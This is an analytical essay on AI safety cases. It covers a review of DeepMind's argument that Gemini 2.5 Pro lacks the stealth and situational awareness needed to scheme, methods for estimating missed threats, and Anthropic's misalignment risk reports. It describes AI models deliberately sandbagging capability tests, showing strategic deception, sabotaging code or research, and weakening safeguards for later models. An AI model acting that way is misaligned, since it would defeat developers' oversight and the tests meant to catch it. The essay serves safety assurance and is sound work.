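The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used this safety case to decide on a release or meant it only as research. Google did use DeepMind's argument for the next model, Gemini 3 Pro. The *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) calls the approach exploratory and sets no explicit criteria for acceptable risk. But when outside testers found that the model had a substantial tendency towards strategic deception in certain limited circumstances, Google concluded that severe harm was very unlikely because the model lacked stealth and situational awareness. It had solved one of four stealth challenges and three of eleven situational awareness challenges.

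### The steps of the review

The reviewers first studied safety case methods. Each then read DeepMind's paper alone and wrote down any doubts, including whether the safety case seemed complete. After that, they checked the case's scope and logic as a group.

DeepMind had not published a description of the whole system, so the team built its own model of the system, with 11 components in four layers. One layer contains the people who set tasks and review the results, and another contains the software that assembles prompts, stores memory and coordinates the language model's steps. The third contains only the language model, and the last contains the permissions, monitors, logs and tools. According to Barrett and colleagues, DeepMind's tests covered only the language model. That may be slightly too strong, since Google ran the tests on Gemini 3 Pro with extra software to help it plan. Still,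 the exercise drew the reviewers' attention to ways the rest of the system could make a language model more dangerous. For example, a prompt or a stored memory can give a model information about its situation that it could not have worked out alone.

The team then brainstormed pathways as a group and developed four in detail. Other members weighed the test results and looked for counter-examples. They judged that the tests moderately supported the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro performed poorly on these tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities that would matter in real use. Nine of the eleven awareness tests were variations on one problem, in which the model has to notice that it must change a configuration file.

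Finally, the reviewers wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that a safety case has not established its conclusion. The first is that behavioural tests cannot show that a dangerous ability is absent, partly because a model might underperform on purpose. The second is that DeepMind relied on human oversight without specifying it, although AI systems can produce more work than people can check. The third is that testing a product gives little evidence of whether the company will control later changes to it or resist commercial pressure.

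The published list has 20 defeaters, and the reviewers mark ten of them as already noted by DeepMind. Those ten mostly concern the strength of oversight and the quality of the tests. The reviewers added most on a premise DeepMind had treated as settled, which is how much situational awareness a model needs to cause severe harm. Four of the reviewers' ten defeaters concern this premise, and none of DeepMind's do.

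### Pathways outside the three threat models

Barrett and colleagues considered DeepMind's three threat models a useful start, but found no argument that they were complete and no sign that DeepMind had used a recognised method of hazard analysis. The table compares the threat models with the reviewers' four pathways. The matches in the second column are approximate because they rely on the threat models' names.

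| Reviewers' pathway | Closest DeepMind threat model | Stealth needed | Situational awareness needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A misaligned model weakens safeguards, and a later model exploits this | Code or research sabotage | Generally not | Probably |
| People rely on AI until they no longer understand or control its work | None | No | No |
| A misaligned model causes severe harm directly | Code or decision sabotage | Less than DeepMind assumed | Less than DeepMind assumed |
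| An employee's mistake gives a model unsafe access or instructions | None | Helpful, not necessary | Helpful, not necessary |

The second and fourth pathways do not require hidden intent from the model. In the second, a team hands over more work as a model proves reliable, until nobody understands the work well enough to notice a fault. In the fourth, an employee gives a model more access than its task needs, and the model can do damage accidentally. The reviewers also say they found further kinds of harm, such as disruption of Google's services, but these are less clearly omissions. Sabotaged code could disrupt those services, so these harms may be consequences of a threat DeepMind had already listed.

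Misuse combined with misalignment is another gap. DeepMind's safety framework had separate categories for misuse, AI research and misalignment, and the safety case did not make clear whether it covered a person misusing a scheming model. The reviewers pointed this out, but none of their four pathways develops that combination. They also left for later study the possibility that many copies of a model, each with limited access, could together have more access than any one employee.

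DeepMind was aware of the risk from ordinary error. In April 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) named four main areas of risk (misuse, misalignment, accidents and structural risks) and said it would concentrate on the first two. Google later also listed growing dependence on untrusted AI as a threat, but in its version a misaligned assistant subverts the research, while the reviewers' version could happen even with an aligned model.

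Part of the problem is that DeepMind's paper leaves some pathways out of scope without saying so. Its top-level claim is that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", but the paper mostly discusses harm through scheming. The reviewers recommend narrowing the claim or adding arguments that address the other pathways. If DeepMind added "through scheming", the claim would no longer cover over-reliance and employee mistakes. The two pathways with a misaligned model would remain, and they are the more serious challenge because they fall within the argument's own subject.

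A narrower claim might also leave out something DeepMind wanted to say. The reviewers took the broad wording to be deliberate, on the assumption that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming.

### CrowdStrike and Knight Capital

To test that assumption, the reviewers looked for severe harm that people had caused under ordinary oversight. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. Barrett and colleagues put the losses at $2 billion or more in Britain alone. On August 1, 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. In both cases, a bad change reached a privileged system and the usual controls failed to stop it, without anyone needing exceptional stealth.

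Whether these cases refute DeepMind depends partly on what counts as severe. The safety case sets no threshold, so the reviewers based their own on a New York law and British government guidance. They count a single incident as severe if it causes losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties. Knight Capital lost less than half of the $1 billion. The CrowdStrike incident meets the reviewers' definition but perhaps not DeepMind's, which comes from a different paper and requires incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity".

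If $2 billion is enough to count as severe harm, the CrowdStrike incident contradicts one of DeepMind's supporting claims as written, that people under default oversight cannot cause severe harm. It is also evidence against the broad top-level claim. A model with the same access as CrowdStrike's engineers could make the same kind of mistake, and tests of stealth would be irrelevant to that risk.

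The CrowdStrike update is weaker evidence about scheming because it was an accident, and DeepMind's reasoning was about people who set out to sabotage a company. A saboteur could disguise a harmful change as an honest mistake, which might take little stealth. But companies make enormous numbers of changes, and very few end in disaster. One accident shows that controls sometimes fail, but a saboteur has to find a change that will do the damage and get it past the controls before anyone becomes suspicious.

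Even if severe harm needs no special stealth, DeepMind could still argue that a scheming model needs situational awareness and that Gemini 2.5 Pro doesn't have enough. The safety case would then depend entirely on the awareness tests, nine of which are very similar.

The reviewers mention a third case, the French bank Société Générale, but give no details. It would have been a better test. In 2008 the bank lost about €4.9 billion after a trader hid unauthorised positions from its controls, so the case involves deliberate concealment and a loss well above the reviewers' threshold. DeepMind could reply that the trader was one of the skilled few its argument allows for. Settling that would require a precise definition of "top human-level stealth", which the safety case lacks.

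### Doubts from the first reading

Many of the concerns in the final review had already come up when the reviewers first read the paper individually, before any structured analysis. Barrett and colleagues say this was true "at least when aggregated across the observations of all the team". How much each person noticed depended on their experience with AI, AI evaluations and safety assurance, and some of the team had never worked on safety cases before. The review gives no figures for the effect of experience, and with six readers it can only be an impression, but it fits the suggestion in Strigini's survey that people learn to judge completeness by seeing many cases.

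At the end of the project, the reviewers reread their first notes and found several significant points that nobody had developed. One was that a model doesn't need stealth if nobody is monitoring it effectively. Another was that DeepMind treated scheming ability as something a model either has or lacks, when a model might have it in part. The reviewers had also noticed that DeepMind gave more attention to whether a model could scheme than to whether it would, and they had been unsure whether the argument was about the model's inability or about people's control over it. The first point bears directly on the threat list, but the reviewers didn't develop it during the six-week structured phase. A team could avoid this by assigning each early doubt to someone and reviewing the doubts halfway through.

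This experience suggests that a first reading by an experienced reviewer is good value. Four person-months is about 80 working days, enough for 40 careful first readings if each took two days. The fortieth would probably add little, and some structured work has to follow because a list of first impressions doesn't show which doubts are material. But a developer with a small budget might do better to hire several experienced people with different backgrounds for a few days each than to pay one team for three months. They should include somebody who knows how AI evaluations go wrong and somebody who has assured the safety of other kinds of system, since few people are expert in both.

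The time a review takes may be a bigger obstacle than its cost. DeepMind expected its safety case to hold for the model's immediate successors within four months, and a three-month review would take up most of that period. The reviewers acknowledge that developers will want a faster review and leave open whether one is possible.

### Reasons for working first

Barrett and colleagues recommend that reviewers make their own analysis of pathways and compare it with the developer's, partly to avoid bias from the developer's views and from colleagues'. They favour individual assessment followed by group discussion, which is consistent with the experiments on brainstorming. Working out how the system could fail also helps reviewers understand it better. They learn how strong the evidence needs to be, since a weak argument is not enough when the plausible harms are severe and widespread.

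They also recommend that reviewers try to show that the system is unsafe. The people who wrote the safety case will usually have been looking for reasons to believe it, and starting with the opposite aim corrects for that.

The team did not fully follow its own advice, because all six members had read DeepMind's paper, including its three threat models, before they brainstormed. Their pathways are therefore not independent of DeepMind's list, and the fault-tree experiments suggest that reading it may have led them to overlook other threats. They describe the brainstorm as a group exercise but don't say whether people wrote down pathways alone first. The review shows that outsiders can find pathways a developer left out, but not how many more they would have found without reading the list.

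### Pathways that safeguards may already close

An outsider who doesn't know a system's safeguards may propose pathways that the developer has already closed. The review is open to this objection because its plausibility ratings depend on safeguards, and the reviewers could not find out which ones DeepMind had. They rate all three of their example scenarios for employee mistakes as moderately plausible, but only "without additional defence-in-depth or security measures", and over-reliance as highly plausible without robust oversight. They also did not know whether "internal deployment" meant DeepMind alone or the whole of Google, with about 185,000 employees.

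Some answers appear in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which was published six days before the date on the review and is not a reply to it. The framework defines internal deployment as a release restricted to Google employees and requires extra assessment of high-risk internal uses, such as building security infrastructure, once a model reaches certain capability levels. Google states that background checks and access restrictions deal adequately with the risk of employees misusing models for weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation. These measures may close some misuse pathways, but a background check on an employee does not stop the model they are using from scheming.

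Shah and Farquhar (2026) wrote in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that DeepMind's safety team had worked with Google's security teams to build monitoring into agents used inside the company, and was still improving its coverage. Such monitors could block parts of several of the reviewers' pathways. Shah and Farquhar do not say which pathways, or whether the monitors existed when Google's staff were using Gemini 2.5 Pro. They discuss the stealth and awareness tests without mentioning the review, and DeepMind does not appear to have published a reply to it. The framework still cites the original safety case.

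The objection is a good reason not to count every pathway an outsider proposes as a material omission, but it doesn't justify leaving a pathway off the list because a safeguard has closed it. If a monitor is all that prevents a severe harm, the safety case depends on that monitor, and readers need to know this in case somebody switches it off. The developer can respond to a proposed pathway like this by naming the safeguard and giving evidence that it works. Barrett and colleagues ask developers for much the same thing: a log of hazards with an argument that it is complete, a pathway analysis that includes human error and excessive permissions, and evidence that the stated controls were in place. They accept that some of this may have to stay confidential.

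The reviewers say that if they had been in closer contact with DeepMind, they could have rejected the safety case early and asked for the full pathway analysis before doing more work. That would have saved time, but they would also have seen DeepMind's list before making their own. DeepMind should first give reviewers a description of the system, then share its threat list and safeguards only after they have written down their own pathways. The reviewers would know enough from the description to avoid the more far-fetched ideas, and DeepMind could remove the pathways its safeguards already block.

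## Estimating missed threats from the overlap between independent lists

If DeepMind's reviewers had written down their pathways before reading the company's threat models, they would have produced a second, independent list of threats from the same system. Two such lists can fill each other's gaps, and their overlap helps estimate how many threats both missed. If two teams search separately and find mostly the same threats, they have probably found most of what people like them can find, but if their lists mostly differ, many more threats probably remain.

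Biologists use this reasoning, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They catch some, mark them, release them and later catch a second batch. If half of the second batch have marks, the first catch was probably about half of the population.

### The formula

Suppose that a system has N threats, and that the first team has a chance p₁ of finding any one of them and the second team a chance p₂. On average, the first team will find n₁ = Np₁ threats and the second n₂ = Np₂. If the teams work independently, the number that both find will average m = Np₁p₂. Multiplying n₁ by n₂ and dividing by m removes the unknown chances and leaves

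N = n₁n₂ / m

If one team finds 12 threats and the other 10, with 6 in common, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 6 = 20. The teams have found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different threats between them, so about 4 are missing.

The overlap also gives a detection rate for each team. The second team found 6 of the first team's 12 threats, or 50%, and the first team found 6 of the second's 10, or 60%. Unlike a seeded-omission test, this method doesn't require anyone to delete threats from a list.

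With numbers this small, the estimate is very rough. The Chapman method, a common refinement, adds one to each of the three counts before the calculation and subtracts one from the result. It gives a total of 19.4, but the 95% confidence interval extends to about 25, so anything from none to nine threats could be missing. The formula also doesn't account for severity, so four missing threats might all be trivial, or one of them might overturn the safety case.

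### Similar teams and obscure threats

*Measuring Hazard Identification* (Caseley, Guerra and Froome, 2006) gives an example of how the formula can mislead. One team finds 30 hazards, another finds 20, and all 20 are on the first team's list. The estimated total is 30 × 20 / 20 = 30, so nothing seems to be missing. The first team may indeed have found everything. But the second team may have hastily listed only the hazards that anyone would notice, in which case the overlap is almost no evidence about whether both teams missed harder ones.

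The formula assumes that every threat is equally easy to find. Suppose a system has 10 obvious threats, which each team has a 90% chance of finding, and 20 obscure ones, which each team has a 10% chance of finding. On average, each team finds 11 threats, and 8.3 of these are on both lists. The formula gives a total of 14.6. Since the teams have found 13.7 between them, the formula implies that they missed about one threat, but they actually missed about 16.

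Shared training has the same effect, because it gives both teams the same blind spots. A threat that neither team could have thought of does not affect the overlap, so the formula's estimate leaves it out.

The estimate can also be too high. A team of fraud investigators and a team of machine learning engineers might each find 10 threats, with only 2 in common, because they looked in different places. The formula would then give an estimated total of 50. A small overlap is still a useful warning because it shows that each team missed most of what the other found, but a large overlap is much weaker evidence that the lists are complete.

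### Deciding when two entries match

Someone also has to decide which entries describe the same threat. Caseley and colleagues found some pairs easy to match, such as "Exposure to excessive noise" and "High audible noise level", although the second could also mean noise that gives away a military position. Others were harder, such as when one list had separate entries for stressful working conditions, poor training and poor technical manuals, while the other had only "Human error".

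In the example of 12 and 10 threats, changing a single match makes a large difference:

| Threats in common | Found altogether | Estimated total | Estimated missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 18 | 30 | 12 |
| 5 | 17 | 24 | 7 |
| 6 | 16 | 20 | 4 |
| 7 | 15 | 17 | 2 |

A developer who wants a reassuring result could get one by counting loosely similar entries as matches. The people doing the matching should therefore agree on their rules before they see the lists, and should not know who wrote which entry.

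### Software with known faults

Nobody knows the true number of threats from an AI system, so nobody can check an estimate of it directly. Software inspection allows a better test of such estimates, because later development reveals faults that inspectors missed.

*A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models and the Detection Profile Method* (Briand, El Emam and Freimut, 1998) used inspections from NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. In 1994 and 1995, software professionals there read requirements documents for satellite ground software and noted the defects. They worked without a prescribed reading technique or a group meeting. The documents had about as many defects as a typical threat list has entries; one had 15.

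The researchers combined the inspectors' results into every possible group of two to six people, including 66 pairs, and compared each group's estimate with the true number of defects. The table shows the results for a version of the simple formula that can handle more than two inspectors, and for the jackknife, an alternative that allows for some defects being harder to find than others.

| Inspectors | Simple formula: no estimate possible | Simple formula: largest overestimate | Jackknife: no estimate possible | Jackknife: largest overestimate |
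|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 29% of groups | 0% | 0% of groups | 13% |
| 3 | 2% | 20% | 8% | 47% |
| 4 | 0% | 7% | 0% | 60% |
| 5 | 0% | 7% | 0% | 87% |
| 6 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 80% |

With two inspectors, the simple formula never overestimated the total, and the middle half of its errors spanned 40 percentage points. It gave no estimate for 29% of pairs, presumably because they had no defects in common and the formula would have divided by zero. Leaving out those pairs makes the formula look more consistently low than it is, since the estimate for a pair with no overlap would have been infinitely high. The groups also shared many members, so 66 pairs provide less evidence than 66 separate inspections would.

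In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001) similarly found that the methods generally underestimated the number of defects, and that none was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. They recommended the jackknife, which in its simplest form takes the number of defects found and adds a fraction of those that only one inspector found. The fraction is half for two inspectors and three quarters for four.

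The jackknife only partly corrects for obscure threats. In the invented example with 10 obvious and 20 obscure threats, four teams would find about 17 of the 30 on average, and the jackknife would estimate a total of about 21.

Briand and colleagues tried correcting estimates by the average error in past inspections, but they identified theoretical limits to this approach, which their data confirmed. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, also found that the basic method underestimates the remaining faults, but they had more success with a correction based partly on experience. AI developers don't yet have the record of past threat lists and later discoveries needed to calculate either kind of correction.

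Inspectors' own guesses may rival all these formulas. In one study that Briand and colleagues cite, inspectors estimated what share of the defects they had found, and the median error was zero. They did much better than people in the fault-tree experiments, perhaps because the inspectors had seen on earlier projects which faults turned up later.

The method has been tested far more than it has been used. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* found that most of the software research evaluated the formulas, usually favouring the jackknife, and that experience of applying them was still needed.

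### Two defence contractors

Hazard lists are closer to threat lists than lists of software defects are. Caseley and colleagues applied the formula to the hazard logs of two contractors competing to supply the British Ministry of Defence with equipment for a land vehicle. The contractors worked from the same user requirements and safety standard, and spent a similar amount of time (344 and 350 hours) on three tasks related to identifying hazards.

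Halfway through the assessment, one contractor had listed 45 hazards and the other 33, with 22 in common. Together they had found 56, and the formula gave an estimated total of 67.5. The hazards on only one list included excessive vibration and inadequate ventilation, neither of which seems obscure. By the end, the contractors had 40 and 41 hazards, with 35 in common. Together they had found 46, and the estimated total was 46.9, so less than one hazard seemed to be missing.

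Caseley and colleagues suggest that the contractors' work had matured. That is plausible, but the final estimate of 46.9 hazards is lower than the 56 on the two earlier lists. Some hazards may have disappeared as the designs changed, or the contractors may have merged entries. A different auditor did the second comparison without seeing the first, and may have accepted looser matches. Both contractors used the same hazard analysis method, along with checklists and experience from similar projects, so their lists could have become more alike without becoming complete.

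The comparison was useful even without the estimate, because the ministry told the winning contractor about some of its possible omissions. It also showed where the contractors disagreed about the severity of hazards both had found. They gave the same rating to 23 of the 35 shared hazards, but for two others, one contractor chose "negligible" and the other "catastrophic". Most of the differences in severity had a reasonable explanation, such as one design using more toxic materials.

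### Two hospital studies

In 2009, two groups of health professionals from the same English hospital trust separately analysed how their hospitals used vancomycin and gentamicin, antibiotics that can damage the kidneys and hearing. Shebl (2010), in *Promoting patient safety using Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (FMEA)*, describes the study. Each group had seven members and held four 90-minute meetings. Using failure mode and effects analysis, they mapped the process, listed how each step could fail, and scored each failure for severity, probability and how easily staff would detect it.

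Each group listed 50 failures, but only 17 were on both lists. The formula gives an estimated total of 50 × 50 / 17, or about 147 failures. The groups together found 83, so both would have missed about 64, and each group's estimated detection rate is only 34%. Matching was difficult here too. One group's "Not finding the doctor to write prescription" corresponded to three separate entries on the other list.

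The groups did not agree any better on the worst failures. Their top fives had no failures in common, and one group gave the 17 shared failures nearly four times the total risk score that the other did. The groups' membership may explain some of the differences. The group with a laboratory manager made laboratory analysis a separate step, while the group with four pharmacists included pharmacy review twice.

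Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, compared what the two groups had listed with 22 relevant incidents from a three-year period in the hospitals' incident database. Thirteen were of types that the groups had identified. Seven of the other nine were omitted doses, which neither group had listed although they were the most common type of incident in the database. The small overlap between the groups' lists correctly suggested that a lot was missing, but it could not identify omitted doses as one of the gaps.

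Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, compared two groups at a London service for patients taking warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Each group had three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer. One group used the structured what-if technique for two hours and found 61 risks. The other used a healthcare version of failure mode and effects analysis for six hours and found 72. Fewer than half of the risks on either list had even a partial match on the other. None of the 12 most serious risks that the second group wanted to analyse further had a full match on the first group's list.

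Potts and colleagues then estimated the total number of risks. Two of them had matched the lists separately, with only moderate agreement at first (a kappa of 0.48), and had added a category for partial matches. Counting each partial match as half a match, they used the Chapman method to estimate a total of 190. The method would have given about 150 if they had counted partial matches as full matches, and about 258 if they had ignored them. The number of risks still to find could therefore be anywhere from about 46 to 141, before allowing for other sources of error.

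| Comparison | Entries on the two lists | In common | Found altogether | Estimated total | Estimated missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence contractors, midpoint | 45 and 33 | 22 | 56 | 68 | 12 |
| Defence contractors, end | 40 and 41 | 35 | 46 | 47 | 1 |
| Hospital antibiotics | 50 and 50 | 17 | 83 | 147 | 64 |
| Warfarin service | 61 and 72 | About 23 | About 110 | 190 | About 80 |

Even the estimate of 190 leaves out a whole area of risk. Both groups in the warfarin study worked from the same diagram of the service's tasks, which covered only what the service controlled. Earlier investigations had found that the most serious risks arose when patients moved between services, for example through poor communication with family doctors, but these risks were largely absent from both lists. Neither group mentioned hygiene or needle safety, although the clinics took blood samples. One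 group discussed whether patients understood their treatment but set the subject aside because it didn't fit the method.

The same could happen with an AI system. If a developer gives two teams a description that leaves out one of the model's permissions, both teams will probably miss the threats that depend on that permission. Their lists could then match closely and still have the same serious gap.

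### Seven teams at an ammonia plant

The European ASSURANCE project had a more encouraging result. Between 1998 and 2001, seven teams from organisations such as the British Health and Safety Executive and the Dutch research institute TNO each analysed the risks of the same ammonia storage plant. Some started from an accident and worked back to its causes, some started from individual faults and worked forward, and others went through the plant area by area with checklists (Markert, Nivolianitou and Christou, *ASSURANCE*, 2000).

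Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues (2002) report in *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* that the teams' accident scenarios differed substantially in detail, but that every team identified the most important hazardous events. This suggests that separate teams can agree on the main dangers even if their full lists have little in common. The hospital groups did not agree in this way, so such agreement cannot be assumed.

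The ammonia teams were professional risk analysts, and the main danger was already clear because the plant stored large amounts of one toxic chemical in tanks and pipes, which fail in well-known ways. Frontier AI has no comparable history of accidents to work from. The teams had also visited the plant together, shared the answers to their questions and adopted common assumptions. These advantages would help them find real hazards but would also make their lists more alike.

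Lauridsen and colleagues note in a footnote that the agreement concerns the scenarios that matter most for calculating the plant's overall risk. They warn that applying it to accident prevention would be misleading, because the methods differ greatly in how well they identify possible hazards and ways to prevent them. A safety case needs to cover both the main contributors to risk and the wider range of hazards and preventive measures. The project kept its detailed comparison of the lists private, so outsiders cannot calculate an overlap estimate from it.

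Estimates of the same accident's probability could differ greatly. For a truck breaking away from its loading arm, the highest estimate of the yearly frequency was more than 10,000 times the lowest. Two identical threat lists could therefore lead to opposite conclusions about whether a system is safe.

### A small trial for AI threat lists

There appears to be no published estimate of this kind for an AI threat list. Red-teaming data would be hard to use for one, even though several people often search the same model for weaknesses. *STAR* (2024), a paper on making red-teaming more systematic, warns that people given an open-ended task tend to gravitate towards familiar or easily exploited weaknesses. Rewards for finding easily identified harms can make this worse. Both effects would increase the overlap and make the number of missing threats look too small. Bengio and colleagues also note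 that a red team's instructions, tools and make-up can change which risks it covers, so two teams with different instructions would not be searching the same set of threats.

Two people could produce an estimate, but the software results suggest that four is the minimum for a useful one. The smallest worthwhile trial would therefore have four reviewers, each working alone on a safety case whose threat list is still unpublished:

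1. Someone who knows the system writes a description of its uses, tools and permissions, and a colleague checks it for gaps. Every reviewer receives the same description, scope and definition of serious harm.
2. The reviewers, chosen for their different backgrounds, spend two days writing down threats. For each one, they state what the model does, what access it uses and what harm follows. They do not see the developer's list or one another's.
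3. Two other people match the entries separately, without knowing who wrote them. A reasonable rule is that two entries are the same threat if the same safeguards and evidence would answer both.
4. The organiser calculates the jackknife estimate twice, once with partial matches counted as the same threat and once with them counted as different threats, and reports both results.

The organiser should not give each reviewer a different part of the system to examine. That would be a sensible way to find more threats, but it would artificially reduce the overlap between their lists and make the estimate of missed threats far too high. Four language models would be cheaper than four people, but the models' shared training data would probably increase the overlap and make the estimate too low.

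If the matching takes each person a day, the trial would take about ten working days, plus the time to write the description. The review of DeepMind's safety case took about 80 working days.

The organiser can then partly test the estimate against the developer's own list. Suppose the four reviewers name 18 different threats, 8 of which only one reviewer named. The jackknife estimates that they missed three quarters of 8, or about 6, for a total of 24. If the developer's list contains 9 valid threats that no reviewer named, at least 27 exist and the estimate was too low. If it contains only 2, the estimate could still be right, in which case about 4 threats are missing from all five lists. The organiser should keep the lists and record any threats that come to light later, because software researchers learned from such records that two inspectors were not enough.

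## Allowing for unlisted threats in the safety case

Some threats, called residual threats, remain unlisted even after a careful search. Developers can't describe these threats in a safety case, but they can say how likely it is that a serious one exists and how well the safeguards would cope with it. Anthropic made one of the more explicit attempts to do this, for misalignment, in its company-wide report of August 14, 2026.

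### Anthropic's argument about unlisted pathways

Anthropic defines misalignment risk as the catastrophic harm it expects from misaligned behaviour by its most capable models, after allowing for safeguards. It splits this into three parts:

total risk = risk through the eight listed pathways + risk through other pathways + risk from engineered misalignment

Engineered misalignment is misalignment that a person or an AI system caused on purpose, for example by poisoning the model's training data. The other two parts cover misalignment that nobody intended. The equation is true by definition because every case belongs to exactly one part. "Risk through other pathways" corresponds to u, the risk from everything a threat list leaves out.

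Anthropic then makes eight numbered claims. Claim 7, "Threat modeling is sufficient", deals with the unlisted pathways, Claim 8 deals with engineered misalignment, and the other six support the argument about the listed pathways.

There is a reasonable case for Claim 7. Anthropic's staff looked for ways that misalignment could lead to catastrophe and came up with these eight. For each, they argue that it is unlikely or that they would notice and stop it in time. Some of these arguments would also apply to an unlisted pathway. For example, Anthropic claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately get round human oversight. A model without them would struggle to follow any pathway that depends on secrecy. Anthropic's monitors also check for deception, weakened security and attempts to avoid observation, whatever the model is trying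 to achieve.

The main evidence that the list is long enough is that capable people thought hard about it, and nobody has measured how often such effort misses a threat. The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, accepts that the eight pathways are plausible but denies that ruling them out rules out everything else. He compares them to test questions that a student has already seen. Anthropic designed its arguments and safeguards with these eight in mind, so its success against them is weak evidence that it would succeed against a ninth. A fairer test would be to freeze the safeguards, ask outsiders for new pathways, and count how many the safeguards would stop.

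The report's definitions make Claim 7 even more important. According to thezvi, misalignment counts as "severe" if it could contribute to one of the priority pathways. Anthropic's claims that severe misalignment is unlikely therefore don't cover a model that could do great damage by another route. Only Claim 7 does. Anthropic's arguments put the risk through the listed pathways at "very low", but it rates the risk through other pathways and the risk from engineered misalignment only as "low". Taken literally, most of the risk could lie outside the list. (These labels have no precise definitions, so that may be reading too much into them.)

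In February, Anthropic declined to argue that "our limited taxonomy of risks is sufficient" and made only a narrower claim. It did so in a short section on other pathways that appears in both its sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6 and its first company-wide report.

| Anthropic report | Pathways | Claim about everything else |
|---|---|---|
| Two reports, February 2026 | 8 | The listed pathways, and others with similar risk factors and safeguards, cover the vast majority of the risk |
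| Update on Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 6 | The same, in nearly the same words |
| Company-wide report, August 2026 | 8 | "Threat modeling is sufficient" |

Anthropic's April update leaves out sabotage at other AI developers and within governments. But in February, Anthropic wrote that, apart from use at AI developers, governments accounted for a large majority of the remaining risk. Perhaps it expected governments to make little use of Mythos Preview, but the update's section on other pathways doesn't give a reason. As with the leaks pathway, the completeness claim hardly changed when the list got shorter.

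The August report improves on February's in one respect. The February threat model included innocent mistakes, but no pathway covered them. According to thezvi, Anthropic explicitly excluded them in August, so readers can at least see that this threat needs to be addressed elsewhere.

### Completeness as a step in the argument

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* recommends adding a written side-claim wherever the supporting claims alone don't prove the conclusion. In one example, a developer claims that it can detect a new type of cyberattack and take its model offline within seven days. Three smaller claims each set a time limit for one stage of this process. Together they prove the seven-day claim only if staff start each stage as soon as the previous one ends, so the developer has to state that as a side-claim. Reviewers can then ask what might cause a delay.

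A completeness claim does the same job for a threat list. Once the authors have written it down, reviewers can challenge it with any of three types of defeater:

- A rebutting defeater contradicts the claim directly, as when somebody names a serious threat that is not on the list.
- An undermining defeater attacks the quality of the evidence. For example, the reviewers may have read the threat list before they brainstormed.
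- An undercutting defeater accepts the evidence but denies that it supports the claim. A crosswalk to the MIT repository's 24 subdomains can be free of errors and still be no evidence that the list includes every sabotage pathway.

The authors should also say what would make them reconsider the list. In both February reports, Anthropic listed 13 claims on which its conclusion depended, with examples of events that would cast doubt on each. One claim is that no major government relies heavily on a Claude model. The completeness claim is not among the 13, and several of the events concern only the pathways already in the report. Anthropic would probably have revised its assessment if somebody had found a ninth pathway, but it had not committed to doing so.

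A completeness step for a list of sabotage pathways could look like this:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The chance that the list omits a threat that would change the conclusion is at most 20% |
| Evidence | Two clean checks: a brainstorming session by people who had not seen the list, and a review by an outside team that wrote its own pathways first |
| Limits of the evidence | Neither check was likely to find combinations of threats |
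| Protection against unlisted threats | Staff can withdraw the model's permissions within an hour, and have practised doing so |
| Reasons to reopen the list | An incident or a reviewer's pathway that no entry covers; a new tool or permission for the model |

Few decision-makers would be happy with a 20% chance that the conclusion is wrong. The authors could do more checks or make a weaker top-level claim, such as that the risk through the listed pathways is very low. The weaker claim leaves the decision about unlisted threats to whoever approves the system, but it at least makes them aware of that decision.

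### The confidence that each component needs

A top-level claim often depends on several components that all have to be true. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* works through a fragment of a cyber safety case with seven of them. If they are independent, the confidence in the whole is the product of the confidence in each. A more cautious method adds up the doubts instead. With 99.3% confidence in every component, the two methods give almost the same answer:

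0.993⁷ ≈ 0.952

1 − (7 × 0.007) = 0.951

So a developer has to be about 99.3% sure of each component to be 95% sure of the whole. With 95% confidence in each, the product would be only 70%.

Now suppose that one of the seven is the completeness claim, and that the developer is 99.3% sure of the other six.

| Confidence in the completeness claim | Confidence in the whole |
|---|---|
| 99.3% | 95% |
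| 95% | 91% |
| 90% | 86% |
| 80% | 77% |
| 70% | 67% |
| 50% | 48% |

When confidence in completeness is 70%, raising it to 90% would add 19 percentage points to the total, while making the other six certain would add only three.

These figures are better for comparing arguments than for deciding whether a system is safe enough. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, whose method the paper applies, give the same warning, partly because nobody has a reliable way to choose the starting probabilities. In a study that the paper cites, 13 of 19 practitioners had a negative view of putting numbers on confidence, and only one had a positive view.

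Confidence is higher when two separate arguments support the same component. Suppose a developer is 70% sure that its list is complete, and 80% sure that its general safeguards would stop a threat the list had missed. The component then fails only if the list has an omission and the safeguards don't stop it. If the two are independent, the chance of that is 0.3 × 0.2, or 6%, and confidence in the whole safety case rises from 67% to 90%.

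This is the best reason for a developer to argue, as Anthropic does, that its safeguards also cover unlisted pathways. But the two arguments are unlikely to be fully independent. Developers can't design a safeguard for a threat nobody thought of, so the safeguards probably work less well against unlisted threats than listed ones.

### Two clean checks

Checks combine in much the same way. If 100 of 200 safety cases have a material omission, a check that detects half of all omissions misses 50. If a second check independently detects half of those, 25 remain undetected. The 100 safety cases with complete lists also pass both checks, so 125 pass in total, and 25 of them (20%) have an omission.

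If the second check misses exactly the same threats as the first, it finds none of the 50. Then 150 safety cases pass both checks, and 50 of them (33%) have an omission, the same as after one check.

| Clean checks, each detecting half of omissions | Chance of an omission if independent | Chance if all share the same blind spots |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 20% | 33% |
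| 3 | 11% | 33% |
| 4 | 6% | 33% |

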